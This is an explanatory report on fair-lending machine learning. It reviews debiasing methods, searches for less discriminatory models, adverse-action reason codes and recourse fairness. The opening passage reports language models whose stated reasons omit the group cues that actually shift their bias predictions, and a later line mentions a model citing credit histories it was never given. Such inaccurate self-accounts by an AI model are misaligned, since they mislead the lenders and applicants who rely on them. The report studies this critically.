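Wang and colleagues measured such omissions in the hate-speech task. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose the five words in each comment that best justified its prediction. In the 1,904 cases where it left out the group word, changing the group still moved the predicted probability by an average of 1.49 percentage points, compared with 3.55 points when it included the word. The model's reasons therefore revealed some information about bias, but far less than the attribution method did, which had separated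 the predictions into averages of 5.02 and 0.09.

Asking a model directly about bias worked even less well. Qwen3-4B labelled only 86 of its 4,000 predictions as relying on bias or stereotypes, and these were less sensitive to a change of group than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, flagged 399 of the same predictions. Changing the group moved the flagged predictions by an average of 4.42 points, but it also moved the other 3,601 by an average of 2.35 points.

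Both are open models from 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to the systems a lender would use today. The researchers also excluded models that write out their reasoning before answering. A lender can still test whether an applicant's name or neighbourhood affected a recommendation by using paired applications like those described earlier. These test the recommendation itself, so the result does not depend on whether the model's explanation is accurate.

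## Reducing a disparity once it is found

Lenders have traditionally begun by using explanations to find the features that contribute most to the gap between groups. They then drop or modify those features, retrain the model and check whether the gap has narrowed. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in American lending. Most of those who described how their firms reduce disparities named drop-one analysis, in which the lender removes one feature at a time and retrains the model.

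### Why dropping a feature often changes little

Suppose a model scores applicants on whether they use most of their total card limit (high total use) and whether they have a card at its limit. Each score starts at 4%, and the model adds six percentage points for high total use and four for a card at its limit. In group G, 40% of applicants have high total use, compared with 20% in group H. In both groups, 95% of applicants with high total use have a card at its limit, as do 5% of the others. The groups are the same size, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 9%.

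The average score is 1.92 points higher for G. A breakdown of the gap attributes 1.20 of those points to the feature for high total use, so the lender drops it and retrains the model.

| | Original model | After dropping total use |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, G | 8.04% | 7.91% |
| Average score, H | 6.12% | 6.25% |
| Gap | 1.92 points | 1.66 points |
| Approval rate, G | 60% | 59% |
| Approval rate, H | 80% | 77% |
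| Adverse impact ratio (AIR) | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Removing the feature closes only a seventh of the gap, although the feature seemed to account for almost two thirds. Without it, a card at its limit is the best available sign of high total use, so retraining raises the effect of a full card from 4 points to 9.2. The model also predicts default less accurately. It now refuses people whose only problem is one full card, 8% of whom default, and approves people with high total use and no full card, 10% of whom default.

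A real credit file has many more features that can take over in this way. In the FinRegLab study, two of the proposals for repairing the XGBoost model were to drop the features that the tools had linked to the racial disparity. One reduced the disparity but lost a lot of accuracy, and the other lost accuracy without reducing the disparity at all. Results for the logistic regression were somewhat better, partly because the team used an automatic procedure to choose replacements for the dropped features. One of the companies' own models was an exception. Dropping features raised its AIR substantially for a small loss of accuracy, though the gap in average scores did not improve in the same way.

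### Changing how the model learns

A lender can instead keep the features and change the training. One method gives some past cases more weight than others. A common version gives each case in group g with outcome y the weight

w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

With these weights, both groups have the same default rate in the training data. In the earlier postcode example, recorded default rates were 12% for group G and 6% for group H wherever they lived, and the model scored people at 10.8% in postcode 1 and 7.2% in postcode 2. The formula gives each default in G a weight of 0.75 and each default in H a weight of 1.5, with weights close to 1 for people who repaid. The weighted default rate is then 9% for both groups in both postcodes, so postcode no longer predicts default and the model scores everyone at 9%.

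Reweighting has less effect if a factory closure explains the difference between the postcodes. The scores move only to about 10.2% and 7.8%, because postcode still predicts default within each group. Reweighting therefore removes the effect of a pure proxy but leaves much of the effect of a feature that predicts default in every group. It would also remove a group difference that has a real cause, such as savings, if that cause is missing from the file.

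The one reweighting proposal in FinRegLab's study changed almost nothing. FinRegLab suspects this was because it used only four distinct weights, the number the formula above produces for two groups and two outcomes. Another possible explanation is that most of the disparity in credit files resembles the factory closure, which would fit the finding by Fuster and colleagues that reconstructing race added little to a model's accuracy.

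A second method adds a penalty for disparity to the quantity that training minimises:

L(θ) + λ × D(θ)

Here θ stands for the numbers in the model, L is its prediction error and D is a measure of disparity, such as the squared difference between the groups' average scores. The weight λ sets how much error the developer will accept for a smaller disparity. At zero, training ignores the disparity, and as λ grows, the groups' average scores converge. In the postcode example, with squared error and all scores in percentage points, the difference between the two postcodes' scores becomes

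3.6 / (1 + 1.44λ)

If λ is 1, the scores are about 9.7% and 8.3%. Retraining the model with different values of λ produces a set of models with less disparity and more error. FinRegLab's team built one of its searches this way, using a version of the standardized mean difference as the penalty.

The penalty depends only on the scores and group membership, so it has the same effect whether the postcode is a proxy or the factory really closed. It can also hurt some of the people it is meant to help. The members of G who live in postcode 2 now score 8.3% instead of 7.2%, and would pay more if the lender set interest rates by risk. A small change in average scores can also cause a large change in approvals. With a 10% cutoff, the AIR in this example stays at 0.25 until λ reaches about 0.56, when the lender starts approving everyone and the AIR jumps to 1.

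In adversarial debiasing, the developer trains a second model to guess each applicant's group from the credit model's scores. The credit model then minimises

L(θ) − λ × A(θ)

where A is the second model's error. The two take turns. The second model learns to guess better, and the credit model changes its scores to make the guesses worse. If the second model can do no better than chance, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, and so the AIR is 1 at every cutoff. This is a stronger condition than equal averages, and in practice developers choose λ so as to stop well short of it. One engineer told Black and colleagues that a related adversarial technique was "way more impactful than the old drop-one analysis".

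### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

In the last approach, the developer keeps the same training objective but trains many models with different features and settings, then picks one that has a small disparity and is about as accurate as the best. This works because many different models can usually predict default about equally well, which is called model multiplicity.

In a hypothetical example, two models assess 500 applicants from each of two groups, G and H. Both models approve the same 300 people from G and 350 from H, but they disagree about two sets of 100 borderline applicants. People in the first set have long credit histories with a recent late payment, and people in the second have short histories but have always paid their rent. Both sets default at a rate of 8%. The first model approves the first set, which includes 20 people from G, and the second model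 approves the second set, which includes 60.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Total approved | 750 | 750 |
| Approval rate, G | 64% | 72% |
| Approval rate, H | 86% | 78% |
| AIR | 0.74 | 0.92 |

The lender has the same number of loans and defaults with either model. Ordinary training does not favor the second model, and which one the lender gets may depend on a random number used in training or on which past cases were in the sample.

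*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that because of multiplicity, nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, so firms should make reasonable efforts to look for one. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, work out when such an alternative must exist. They measure a model's usefulness as

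U = (share of good payers approved) − λ × (share of defaulters approved)

where λ is now the relative cost of approving defaulters. Suppose group 1 repays more often than group 2. Some rule with equal approval rates is at least as useful as the lender's model whenever the model's U is no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (r₁ − r₂)

The ns are the numbers of people in group 1, people in group 2, people who repay (n₊) and people who default (n₋). The rs are the groups' repayment rates. The formula assumes that predictions start out perfect and that approval rates are then equalised by refusing some good payers in group 1 or approving some defaulters in group 2, whichever reduces accuracy less.

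In the earlier example with eight metrics, each group had 1,000 applicants, and 90% of H and 80% of G would repay. If λ is 1, U* is 0.94. The lender in that example approved 89% of good payers and 40% of defaulters, so its U was only 0.49. A lender therefore can't argue that a disparity is mathematically unavoidable unless its predictions are already close to perfect.

However, the theorem allows a rule to sort people by outcomes that no lender could know in advance. Laufer and colleagues warn that the theorem does not guarantee that a reasonable model with equal approval rates exists or is easy to find. They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But they show that a firm with full information about its applicants can efficiently get as close to the minimum disparity as it likes.

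Researchers tried a very simple search on two public datasets. They retrained the same kind of model with random changes, chose the one with the smallest disparity out of 100, and tested it on new data. On US census data, used to predict high incomes, this lowered the gap in selection rates by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points compared with the average candidate model. The random forests also became slightly more useful, while the logistic regressions became slightly less useful. A small German credit dataset, which had little disparity to begin with, showed no reliable improvement. These gains are modest, but random retraining explores only models very similar to the original. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes searching across different families of models as well as within one, with mortgage lending as its case study.

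### How well automated searches worked on credit files

FinRegLab tested three automated searches on its XGBoost model. One used the disparity penalty, one combined a penalty with adversarial debiasing, and one tried many combinations of features and settings without using race. None needed a list of the features behind the disparity. Each search produced several models, and the table shows the fairest from each if the lender refuses anyone who scores above 20%. The AIRs are calculated from FinRegLab's approximate approval rates.

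| | Minority approval rate | Non-minority approval rate | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 56% | 78% | 0.72 |
| First search | 66% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Second search | 67% | 78% | 0.86 |
| Third search | 76% | 86% | 0.88 |

FinRegLab reports that the automated methods typically raised the AIR by about 10 percentage points and lowered the AUC by about 2.5. A repaired XGBoost model with an AUC of about 0.85 and an AIR of about 0.8 was still better on both measures than the unrepaired logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.82. None of the automated methods was best on every metric, probably because each targeted a different one.

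Part of the improvement in the table may come from more lenient scores. The third search raised approvals in both groups, so the lender would accept about 84% of all applicants instead of 74%. Relaxing the cutoff on the original model would also have raised its AIR, as described earlier. A stricter comparison would have held the total number of approvals constant. This objection applies less to the second search, which raised minority approvals by 11 points without changing the rate for anyone else.

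The searches clearly did better than dropping features. A plausible reason is that a search can make slight adjustments to hundreds of features at once, whereas dropping removes a few completely, and others can replace them during training. An explanation can still be useful for other purposes, such as finding a feature so closely tied to race that using it might count as disparate treatment. Many lenders keep lists of features, which one former regulator described to Black and colleagues as green, yellow and red lists.

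### Whether the improvement will last

If a lender tries enough models, some will have a small disparity on its test data by luck. Black, Gillis and Hall call the deliberate version of this "D-hacking", by which they mean reporting fairness improvements that may not generalise beyond the data used to find them. The usual protection is to choose the model on one set of data and measure its disparity on another.

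FinRegLab did this, and also ran a harder test by applying the repaired models to new applicants from areas with larger Black and Hispanic populations. The minority share was 28% instead of 20%, and 34% of minority applicants defaulted instead of 22%. Accuracy and disparity both got worse, as one would expect, but the repaired models kept their advantage over the originals. Searching again with the new data gave little or no further improvement. This is good evidence that the gains were not just luck, although all the data came from one credit bureau.

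By the time a case reaches court, there may be no unused data left for testing an alternative model. Laufer and colleagues show how easily someone could then produce a misleading one. For example, a rule could approve everyone in the lender's old data who repaid and everyone in the new data whose outcome is still unknown. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. A very flexible model can come close to memorising data in the same way, so they think a court should ask how a model could reasonably be expected to perform in future. For two models of the same type, results on a representative dataset are a fair guide to that performance. If a plaintiff offers a neural network as an alternative to a logistic regression, the court also has to consider whether the lender had enough data to train one reliably.

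A lender might find two models equally good, choose one at random and learn from later applicants that the other would have had a smaller disparity. This is a good reason to switch, but it is weak evidence that the lender did anything wrong, because even a sincere search will pass over models that turn out to be better. In the random forest experiments on census data, the chosen model had the smallest disparity of the candidates on new data only 30% to 37% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore doubt that the law should punish firms for having considered and rejected models that later turn out to have smaller disparities.

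### How much accuracy a lender should give up

In law, a less discriminatory alternative must serve the lender's purpose comparably well, but researchers define such an alternative in different ways. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) uses a fixed dataset. As Laufer and colleagues describe the method, it limits both refusals of good payers and approvals of defaulters, and uses exact optimisation to look for a fairer linear model within those limits. This is more demanding than a limit on overall accuracy, because the alternative can't offset many more bad loans with fewer mistaken refusals. Laufer and colleagues' definition requires expected accuracy at least as high as the original model's and a significantly smaller disparity. Under that definition, a model with a slightly lower AUC would not qualify, however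 much fairer it was.

Lenders also disagree about how much performance to give up for fairness. One interviewee told Black and colleagues about modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful. Other interviewees worked at firms that built thousands of candidate models and accepted the fairest one within 1% or 2% of the best performance. The typical repair in FinRegLab's study would exceed even the 2% limit, since it lowered the AUC by 2.5 points, almost 3% of the original 0.871. A firm with that limit would have to choose a model that lost less AUC and improved the AIR less.

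Some interviewees thought their firms were inconsistent, because a lender might let a model's performance fall by 2.5% to 5% over time before retraining it, yet refuse a much smaller drop to make the model fairer. According to FinRegLab, some people in the industry suggest defining comparable performance as the range a lender already accepts for ordinary business purposes. This seems a sensible starting point, because the lender would have set the range before knowing which alternative it would have to judge. It is not conclusive, since a lender may tolerate gradual decline only because constant retraining is expensive.

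In most firms, fair lending staff advise but the business side makes the final decision, and executives may keep the original model and accept the legal risk. It also matters who bears the losses from a less accurate model. The lender may absorb the extra defaults or pass their cost on through higher prices, and it may refuse some good payers it used to accept. FinRegLab calls for research on whether the loss of accuracy is concentrated in particular groups, which its own tests did not examine. An alternative model can also help one protected group and harm another.

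In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center criticised Upstart, an online lender, for using information about applicants' education. Upstart then agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending for discrimination, a rare public review of a lender's model. The monitor found that Black applicants had lower approval rates, and it identified a possible alternative model with a smaller disparity. By the final report in 2024, the monitor and Upstart had reached an impasse over whether the alternative was accurate enough for the company to be expected to use it, and they had no agreed standard for deciding this.

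### Whether using race in training is disparate treatment

Most debiasing methods require data on each past applicant's group, even though the finished model does not take race as an input. Many lenders fear that using this data is itself disparate treatment, because the developer chooses the model's parameters partly for their effect on a racial group, and some applicants will lose a loan as a result. The counterargument is that the finished model gives the same score to any two people with the same file, whatever their race. Black and colleagues reject the lenders' view of the law but do not argue the point in detail.

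Because of this fear, many firms allow only a separate compliance team to see data on race. One engineer described being told to change a model without being allowed to see the analysis that had found the disparity. Another firm gives its developers a tool that estimates bias but limits how often they can run it, because someone who tried 150 versions could work out demographic information from the results.

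Lenders tend to be more comfortable training many models in the ordinary way and using race only to choose among them. The legal difference between this and a penalty is less clear than it may seem, since either way the lender ends up with a particular model because of its effect on racial groups. But choosing among ordinary models is easier to defend, because the lender might have built any of them anyway.

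Searching for fairer models without data on race seems to reduce accuracy relatively little. When FinRegLab withheld that data for the new set of applicants, two of the automated methods still found comparable models by using predictions of race, though the same improvement in fairness lowered AUC by another one or two points. It is now disputed whether lenders are still expected under US law to search for fairer models.

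### When approval harms the borrower

Most fairness metrics count an approval as a benefit. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, instead modelled what happens to borrowers' credit scores afterwards. In their simulations, a borrower's score rises by 75 points if she repays and falls by 150 if she defaults. If p is her chance of repaying, the average change is

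75p − 150(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above two thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan breaks even at a repayment rate of 80%. Loans to people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying cost this lender money but raise the borrowers' scores on average. Loans to people with a lower chance of repaying cost the lender money and also lower the borrowers' scores on average.

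Liu and colleagues show that a fairness rule can raise or lower a group's average score, depending on how far the lender has to relax its cutoff. In the example with eight metrics, one way to achieve equal opportunity was to approve 133 more people from G who had a 50% risk of default. Under these assumptions, the scores of those 133 people would fall by an average of 37.5 points. A rule meant to help G would have damaged its members' access to credit, and the lower scores would then enter the next set of training data.

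The result is a good reason to check who repays after a model is repaired, but it does not show that lending more to disadvantaged groups usually harms them. A credit score is only one measure of how someone is doing, and a borrower may be glad of a loan even if it lowered her score. The simulation also leaves refused applicants' scores unchanged, but a refusal can leave a young applicant with little credit history for years. And if a debiased model corrects risk estimates that were too high, the people it newly approves will repay more often than the old model predicted.

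FinRegLab's figures do not show clearly how many of the newly approved borrowers defaulted. The white paper reports that false approvals of minority applicants rose by 7, 8 and 16 percentage points in the three searches. It gives the starting rate as about 52% of minority applicants, but that cannot be a share of all minority applicants, since only about 22% of them defaulted. The increases are therefore hard to interpret.

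### Equal outcomes for different reasons

A repaired model may approve both groups equally often and still use different criteria for each. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, call this "hidden procedural bias". They give the example of a lender that evaluates men mainly on credit scores and women mainly on employment history, and argue that this practice breaks the law even if approval rates are equal.

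To look for this, they match each person with someone from the other group who has a similar financial record and the same actual outcome. They then calculate feature attributions for both people with integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference person to the applicant. Both calculations use the same reference person. After scaling the two lists of attributions, g and g′, to the same overall size, they measure

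½ × ‖g − g′‖

which is 0 if the features matter in the same proportions for both people and 1 if their effects are exactly opposite.

On the German credit data, three standard methods for equalising outcomes left about 90% of people with the same prediction as their match but different attributions, compared with 68% for a model with no fairness constraint. Penalising differences in attributions during training cut the share to 17%. The average difference fell from over 0.5 to 0.21, but the AUC also fell, from 0.735 to 0.693. The penalty also reduced the difference on US mortgage data and two other datasets.

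The measure can find a difference even when the model applies one rule to everyone. Suppose a formula adds points for late payments and for high card use. One applicant has only late payments, her match has only high card use, and both get the same score. Their attributions have nothing in common, so the measure gives 0.71, even though group played no part in either score. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between matched people can keep the measure above zero, but they expect this effect to be small when the matches are close. In their simulated data, however, the correct decision depended only on financial features unrelated to group, and 39% of people still fell into the hidden bias category under an unconstrained model with an AUC of 0.992, so some of what the measure detects is probably not bias.

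They also report that penalising differences in attributions on the German data reduced the gap in error rates to zero without any penalty on outcomes, and suggest that consistent reasoning may lead to fair outcomes. The evidence for this is weak. The model's F1 score, a measure that combines two kinds of accuracy, was 0.8235 in that test. A model that approved everyone would get the same score, because 70% of people in this dataset are good risks. It would also have no gap in error rates, because it wouldn't assess credit at all.

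Even so, the lender that judges men and women by different standards does seem to wrong someone. A woman with an excellent credit score and a short employment history could be denied a loan that a man with the same file would get, and equal approval rates don't help her. The same objection applies in the earlier case of the divorced applicant, but not when one formula produces different reasons for people with different files.

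Using different standards for each group might also be fairer in one case. In Gillis's college example, a model that gave the lack of a degree the same weight in both groups overstated the average risk in G, and using different weights corrected the error. Whether this correction seems fair depends on whether one cares more about judging everyone by the same rule or about treating each group accurately.

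## The reasons given to refused applicants

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit generally has to give the principal reasons in an adverse action notice. For most applicants, this notice is the only explanation of a credit model they will see. It rarely contains more than four reasons, and each can be as brief as "length of employment".

### From a score to a few reasons

To write a notice, the lender works out how much each feature contributed to the applicant's score, for instance with SHAP. It ranks the features that counted against her and keeps the top few. It then translates these into reason codes, standard phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". FinRegLab reports that lenders often automate the translation, but someone still has to decide which features belong under which phrase. Other reasons come from rules outside the model, such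 as a ban on lending to anyone with a bankruptcy on file.

Broad phrases are easier for customers to understand than the names of individual features, and they reveal less to competitors. But they leave out information, and four phrases leave out more when they summarise 1,000 features than when they summarise ten.

Lenders often group related features, because a serious problem split across several features can otherwise rank too low in the list of reasons. Suppose missed payments add 0.9 to an applicant's log-odds of default, spread evenly over six features, while recent applications add 0.2 through a single feature. If the lender ranks features one by one, recent applications come first, at 0.2 against 0.15 for each missed-payment feature. Grouping the six features puts missed payments first, at 0.9 against 0.2.

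*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) groups card balance, card limit and the share of the limit used, because any two of them determine the third. However, the lender cannot tell from a large total for the group whether to cite a high balance or a low limit as the reason for refusal. This matters when looking for inherited bias, because the applicant ran up the balance but an earlier lender set the limit.

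### How the comparison changes the reasons

Whether a feature counts against an applicant depends on what the applicant is compared with. The official commentary on the US rules suggests using the average of all applicants or the average of those who only just passed. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) instead proposes a reference point among the applications the model would accept.

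The hypothetical credit card applicant described at the start had a 17% risk of default, above the lender's cutoff of 15%. The table compares her with the average applicant and with two people who narrowly got a card, each with a risk of about 14%. Each cell gives the other person's value and then the contribution to the difference in log-odds.

| Her record | Average applicant | Approved applicant A | Approved applicant B |
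|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of limits used | 30%: +0.75 | 80%: 0 | 40%: +0.60 |
| One late payment | 0.5: +0.30 | None: +0.60 | Two: −0.60 |
| Three recent applications | One: +0.40 | Five: −0.40 | Two: +0.20 |
| Total | +1.45 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

The model and her file are the same in every column, but the comparison changes. Compared with the average applicant, her main problem is card use. Compared with A, her only problem is the late payment. Compared with B, her record of late payments counts in her favour.

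Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit records to measure how often the main reason for a refusal changes with the choice of comparison group. They trained a boosted-tree model, refused the riskiest fifth of applicants and compared each refused applicant they studied with 50 who had narrowly passed. When they chose the 50 most similar to the applicant instead of 50 at random, the main reason changed for 32% of refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. With the same comparison group, the model and the true risk formula gave the same main reason 93% of the time.

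In one case, chosen because the comparison group made such a large difference, the applicant had recently fallen 90 days behind on an account and was using 53% of her card limits. The randomly chosen group also used 53% on average, so the main reason for her refusal was the missed payments. Everyone in the more similar group had also missed payments, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so the main reason became her card use.

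The random comparison also counted the age of her credit file against her, although her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The simulation had made young files safer for people with high card use. Real lending may not work that way, but the case shows how a reason can mislead. A lender may name a factor without saying whether it was too high or too low, and she would naturally take "length of credit history" to mean hers was too short.

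No mathematical method can determine which comparison is right. Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons and concluded that the rules and purposes of the notices support some of the procedure's choices but do not determine others.

### What a notice is for

A refusal notice might be meant to explain the lender's decision, to show the applicant what they could change, or to expose discrimination. These purposes require different information.

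A reasonable explanation for the credit card applicant's refusal is that she uses far more of her limits than most people. The most useful advice may be to wait until one of her three applications no longer counts as recent, since this alone would lower her risk to about 14%. She could also pay her cards down to 70% of their limits. Neither the explanation nor the advice shows whether the lender treats men and women differently.

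*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) connects the first two purposes to different ideas of respect for the applicant. A principal reason works like a justification, and she deserves to know what counted against her even if she can do nothing about it. A counterfactual explanation gives her practical guidance for her next application. Congress expected the notices to educate consumers, but required them in a law against discrimination.

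The purposes can conflict. A factor that nobody can change is useless as advice but may be important evidence of discrimination. Barocas and colleagues warn that advice limited to the easiest changes could hide that a decision depended largely on something like race, and leave the applicant believing she had control over the outcome.

### From one notice to many

A single notice can occasionally reveal unlawful treatment, for example by giving marital status as a reason. A reason that is plainly untrue of the applicant may be a mistake, or it may hide the real one. But a notice describes only one person, so it can't show a disparity between groups. The credit card applicant would get the same notice whether the lender refused 40% of her group and 20% of everyone else, or 20% of both.

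The choice of comparison can also hide what members of a group have in common. Suppose earlier lenders gave most members of group G low card limits. If the present lender compares each refused member with approved people who resemble her, low limits will be common among both the refused and the approved, and will seldom appear as a reason for refusal.

Many notices together could show more. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of groups G and H and sends these notices:

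| Main reason | Notices to G | Notices to H |
|---|---|---|
| Share of limits used | 200 | 80 |
| Late payments | 100 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 100 | 60 |
| Total refused | 400 | 200 |

The lender refuses 200 more people from G than from H, and card use is the main reason for 120 of those extra refusals, so it is a good place for an investigator to start. To compare how often each reason leads to a refusal, she should divide the number of refusals by the number of applicants, not the number of notices. The lender refuses 10% of G's applicants mainly for late payments, compared with 6% of H's. The notices alone could suggest that late payments are less of a problem for G, because they are the main reason on 25% of G's notices and 30% of H's.

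To go further, she would need the files of people the lender approved. If members of H with the same card use and otherwise similar records got loans, the lender may be applying a double standard. If they did not, the groups differ in card use, and she has to find out why. The counts would also mean little if the lender used different comparisons for the two groups, or grouped all its reasons under a phrase as broad as "credit history".

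A lender can investigate its own model better by breaking down the gap in scores, because scores also cover approved applicants. Comparing notices is more useful for outsiders who cannot run the model, provided they know each applicant's group. Agarwal and colleagues used such a comparison in their audit to catch a language model citing credit histories it had not been given.

### How well the tools found reasons

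FinRegLab asked companies to name the four features most responsible for refusing each of 3,000 people whose predicted risk was above 10%. Five companies did so, and the research team added four sets of answers from open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. The test did not cover how these features are translated into reason codes.

The team checked each answer by finding another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features. If those features explained the refusal, the model should usually refuse the second applicant too. The complex models (XGBoost and the large neural network) would have approved 4% of these second applicants when the tool chose the features with the largest positive SHAP values, 28% when LIME chose them, and 33% when they were picked at random. LIME did better on logistic regression, where the approval rate was 18%.

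The tools that ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values did worse on the complex models than the tools that used only positive values. This is probably because ranking by absolute size can list a feature with a large negative value as a reason for refusal, even though that feature helped the applicant.

Improving the four features often changed little. On the complex models, it brought only 13% of refused applicants under the cutoff, even with the positive SHAP rankings. Editing the named features had also had little effect in the tests on racial disparity.

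The tools also disagreed about the reasons. The table shows how many of the four features two tools had in common, on average.

| | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of tools | 1.76 | 0.74 |
| Pairs using positive SHAP values | 2.38 | 1.79 |
| Pairs using LIME | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| All pairs, after grouping features into 14 types of information | 2.60 | 1.50 |
| All pairs, after grouping features into four types of loan product | 3.33 | 3.51 |

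An applicant refused by a complex model could therefore get almost entirely different reasons from two tools. Grouping the features increased agreement, and some of the disagreement was clearly between features that carry similar information. But the last row is weak evidence of real agreement, because two lists drawn from only four categories will overlap heavily whatever the tools have found. A reason as broad as "something about your credit cards" is also not very informative, even when both tools give it.

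### Advice that would win approval

In a second task, FinRegLab asked companies for changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each person approved within 12 months. It told them which features could change in that time and how much they usually changed. The next table averages the results across companies.

| Model | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes per applicant | Changes larger than any in the data |
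|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 8 | 27% |
| Small neural network | 66% | 7 | 32% |
| XGBoost | 36% | 62 | 25% |
| Large neural network | 27% | 137 | 43% |

The averages combine very different strategies. One company's method won approval for 98% of applicants on XGBoost by changing 235 features for each person. Another reached 100% on logistic regression with four changes each, but more than half of those changes were larger than any the researchers had seen over a year. On two of the companies' own models, roughly 30% of applicants could realistically have won approval with about three changes each, almost all within the normal range.

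These results may make the task look harder than it is for people who narrowly miss approval, because the 3,000 included many applicants far above the cutoff. The 10% cutoff was also stricter for some models than for others. And the companies did not know which features tend to change together. Someone who pays off her cards may improve several features at once, or she may gain very little if she takes out a personal loan to do it.

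The study gives good support for separating the reasons for a refusal from advice on what to change. For about 35% of applicants, a company's reasons and its suggested changes had no feature in common. Different companies' suggestions for the same person agreed even less, with no overlap for 62% of applicants on logistic regression and 88% on XGBoost.

### The hidden assumptions in such advice

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind the idea that a list of features will help an applicant. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something she can do. Suppose a lender adds her income in thousands of dollars to twice her years in her current job, and requires a total of 50. She earns $40,000 and has been in her job for three years, so her total is 46. The lender tells her that earning $4,000 more would be enough. She finds a job that pays $5,000 more, but her years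 in the job go back to zero and her total falls to 45. If she had stayed for another year and got a $2,000 raise, she would have reached 50.

Another assumption is that the data can show which change is smallest. Methods normally compare different features by how widely their values vary in the training data. One lender's data might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income and another's to $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different advice, and neither figure reflects how hard either change would be for her.

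The advice also assumes that nothing else in her life depends on the feature. Staying longer in her job might help her get a loan, but she may need to leave for better health insurance.

Finally, the advice assumes that the model won't change, that going further in the advised direction never hurts, and that the only outcomes are approval and refusal. A lender may retrain its model while an applicant is still following the advice, and some scholars think it should have to honour the original offer. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job but not those with five, so she could wait too long before reapplying. The changes needed to get a loan at a high interest rate may also differ from those needed for a low rate. The lender decides which rate the advice aims for, and could choose the one that earns it the most.

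Barocas and colleagues see no easy way for lenders to give refused applicants better advice. A lender would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans, which would invade her privacy. If the lender instead let her try out many possible changes, it might reveal the model. Their conceptual argument does not show how often bad advice does harm, but it shows that a lender has a good deal of discretion even when software writes the notice.

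### Whether fairer models give fairer paths to approval

Recourse is the ability to reverse a refusal by changing one's circumstances. It can differ between groups even when their approval rates are equal. Suppose a lender with a 15% cutoff for default risk approves 60% of both G and H, but the people it refuses have a risk of 16% in H and 40% in G. Those in H need only a slight improvement, while those in G may need years to qualify.

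In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) tested whether correcting a model's predictions also evens out recourse. They used four public credit datasets and one on income, with three types of model and three ways of searching for counterfactuals. They took up to 50 refused people from each group at a time, which gave 3,357 counterfactuals in total. For each group, they measured the average size of the required change, the number of features involved and how far past the cutoff the changed application landed.

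Some corrections made predictions more equal but recourse less so. In the home equity data, reweighting the training cases removed the gap in approval rates among good payers for logistic regression. But across all the datasets, reweighting raised the average gap in the size of the required change from 0.0076 to 0.0121, on a scale from 0 to 1, and evening out the groups' numbers in the training data raised it to 0.0125. Adding or removing cases near the cutoff gave better results, and the gap in how far applications landed past the cutoff fell from 0.200 to 0.0925.

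The study supports the modest conclusion that fairer predictions do not guarantee fairer recourse. It is weaker evidence about which correction to use:

- **The gaps in required change are small.** With 20 features, a rise from 0.0076 to 0.0121 is equivalent to moving one feature by about 9% of its range.
- **Chance could produce some of them.** The researchers counted any gap that favoured the disadvantaged group as zero, so random variation alone would give a positive average. One dataset had only 14 refused people in that group.
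- **The benefit of the best correction is uncertain.** The corrections differed significantly in the size of the required change, but not in the number of features or the distance past the cutoff.
- **The groups are an imperfect test of discrimination.** None was racial, and in the home equity data they were people with short and long credit histories.

Looking for the most similar approved person in the data produced larger gaps than searching freely for good combinations of changes, probably because some groups have fewer approved members to serve as examples. A lender's choice of search method could therefore give one group harder advice than another, even if its model stayed the same. All these measurements also rest on the assumption that distance in the data reflects effort, which Barocas and colleagues question.

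Even if the distances were equal, some applicants might still be unable to use the advice. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that groups should be equally able to understand and act on explanations, and report that no existing metric measures this.

### Explanation and justification

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that lenders owe applicants a justification, not only a technical explanation. An explanation describes how the model reached its score, while a justification connects the facts of the case and the relevant rules to the decision in an argument that the applicant can challenge. The paper's argument concerns European consumer credit law but applies just as well to American notices.

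Górski compares the lender to a judge. Nobody expects a judgment to describe the judge's brain activity, but a judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided the case. Likewise, a bank should tell the applicant what kinds of data it used, why they are relevant and how they affected the decision, rather than answer that the model produced a low score or hand over a list of numerical weights. Górski calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", partly because lawyers in earlier studies struggled to interpret them. Those studies did not test loan applicants, but applicants are unlikely to find the output easier.

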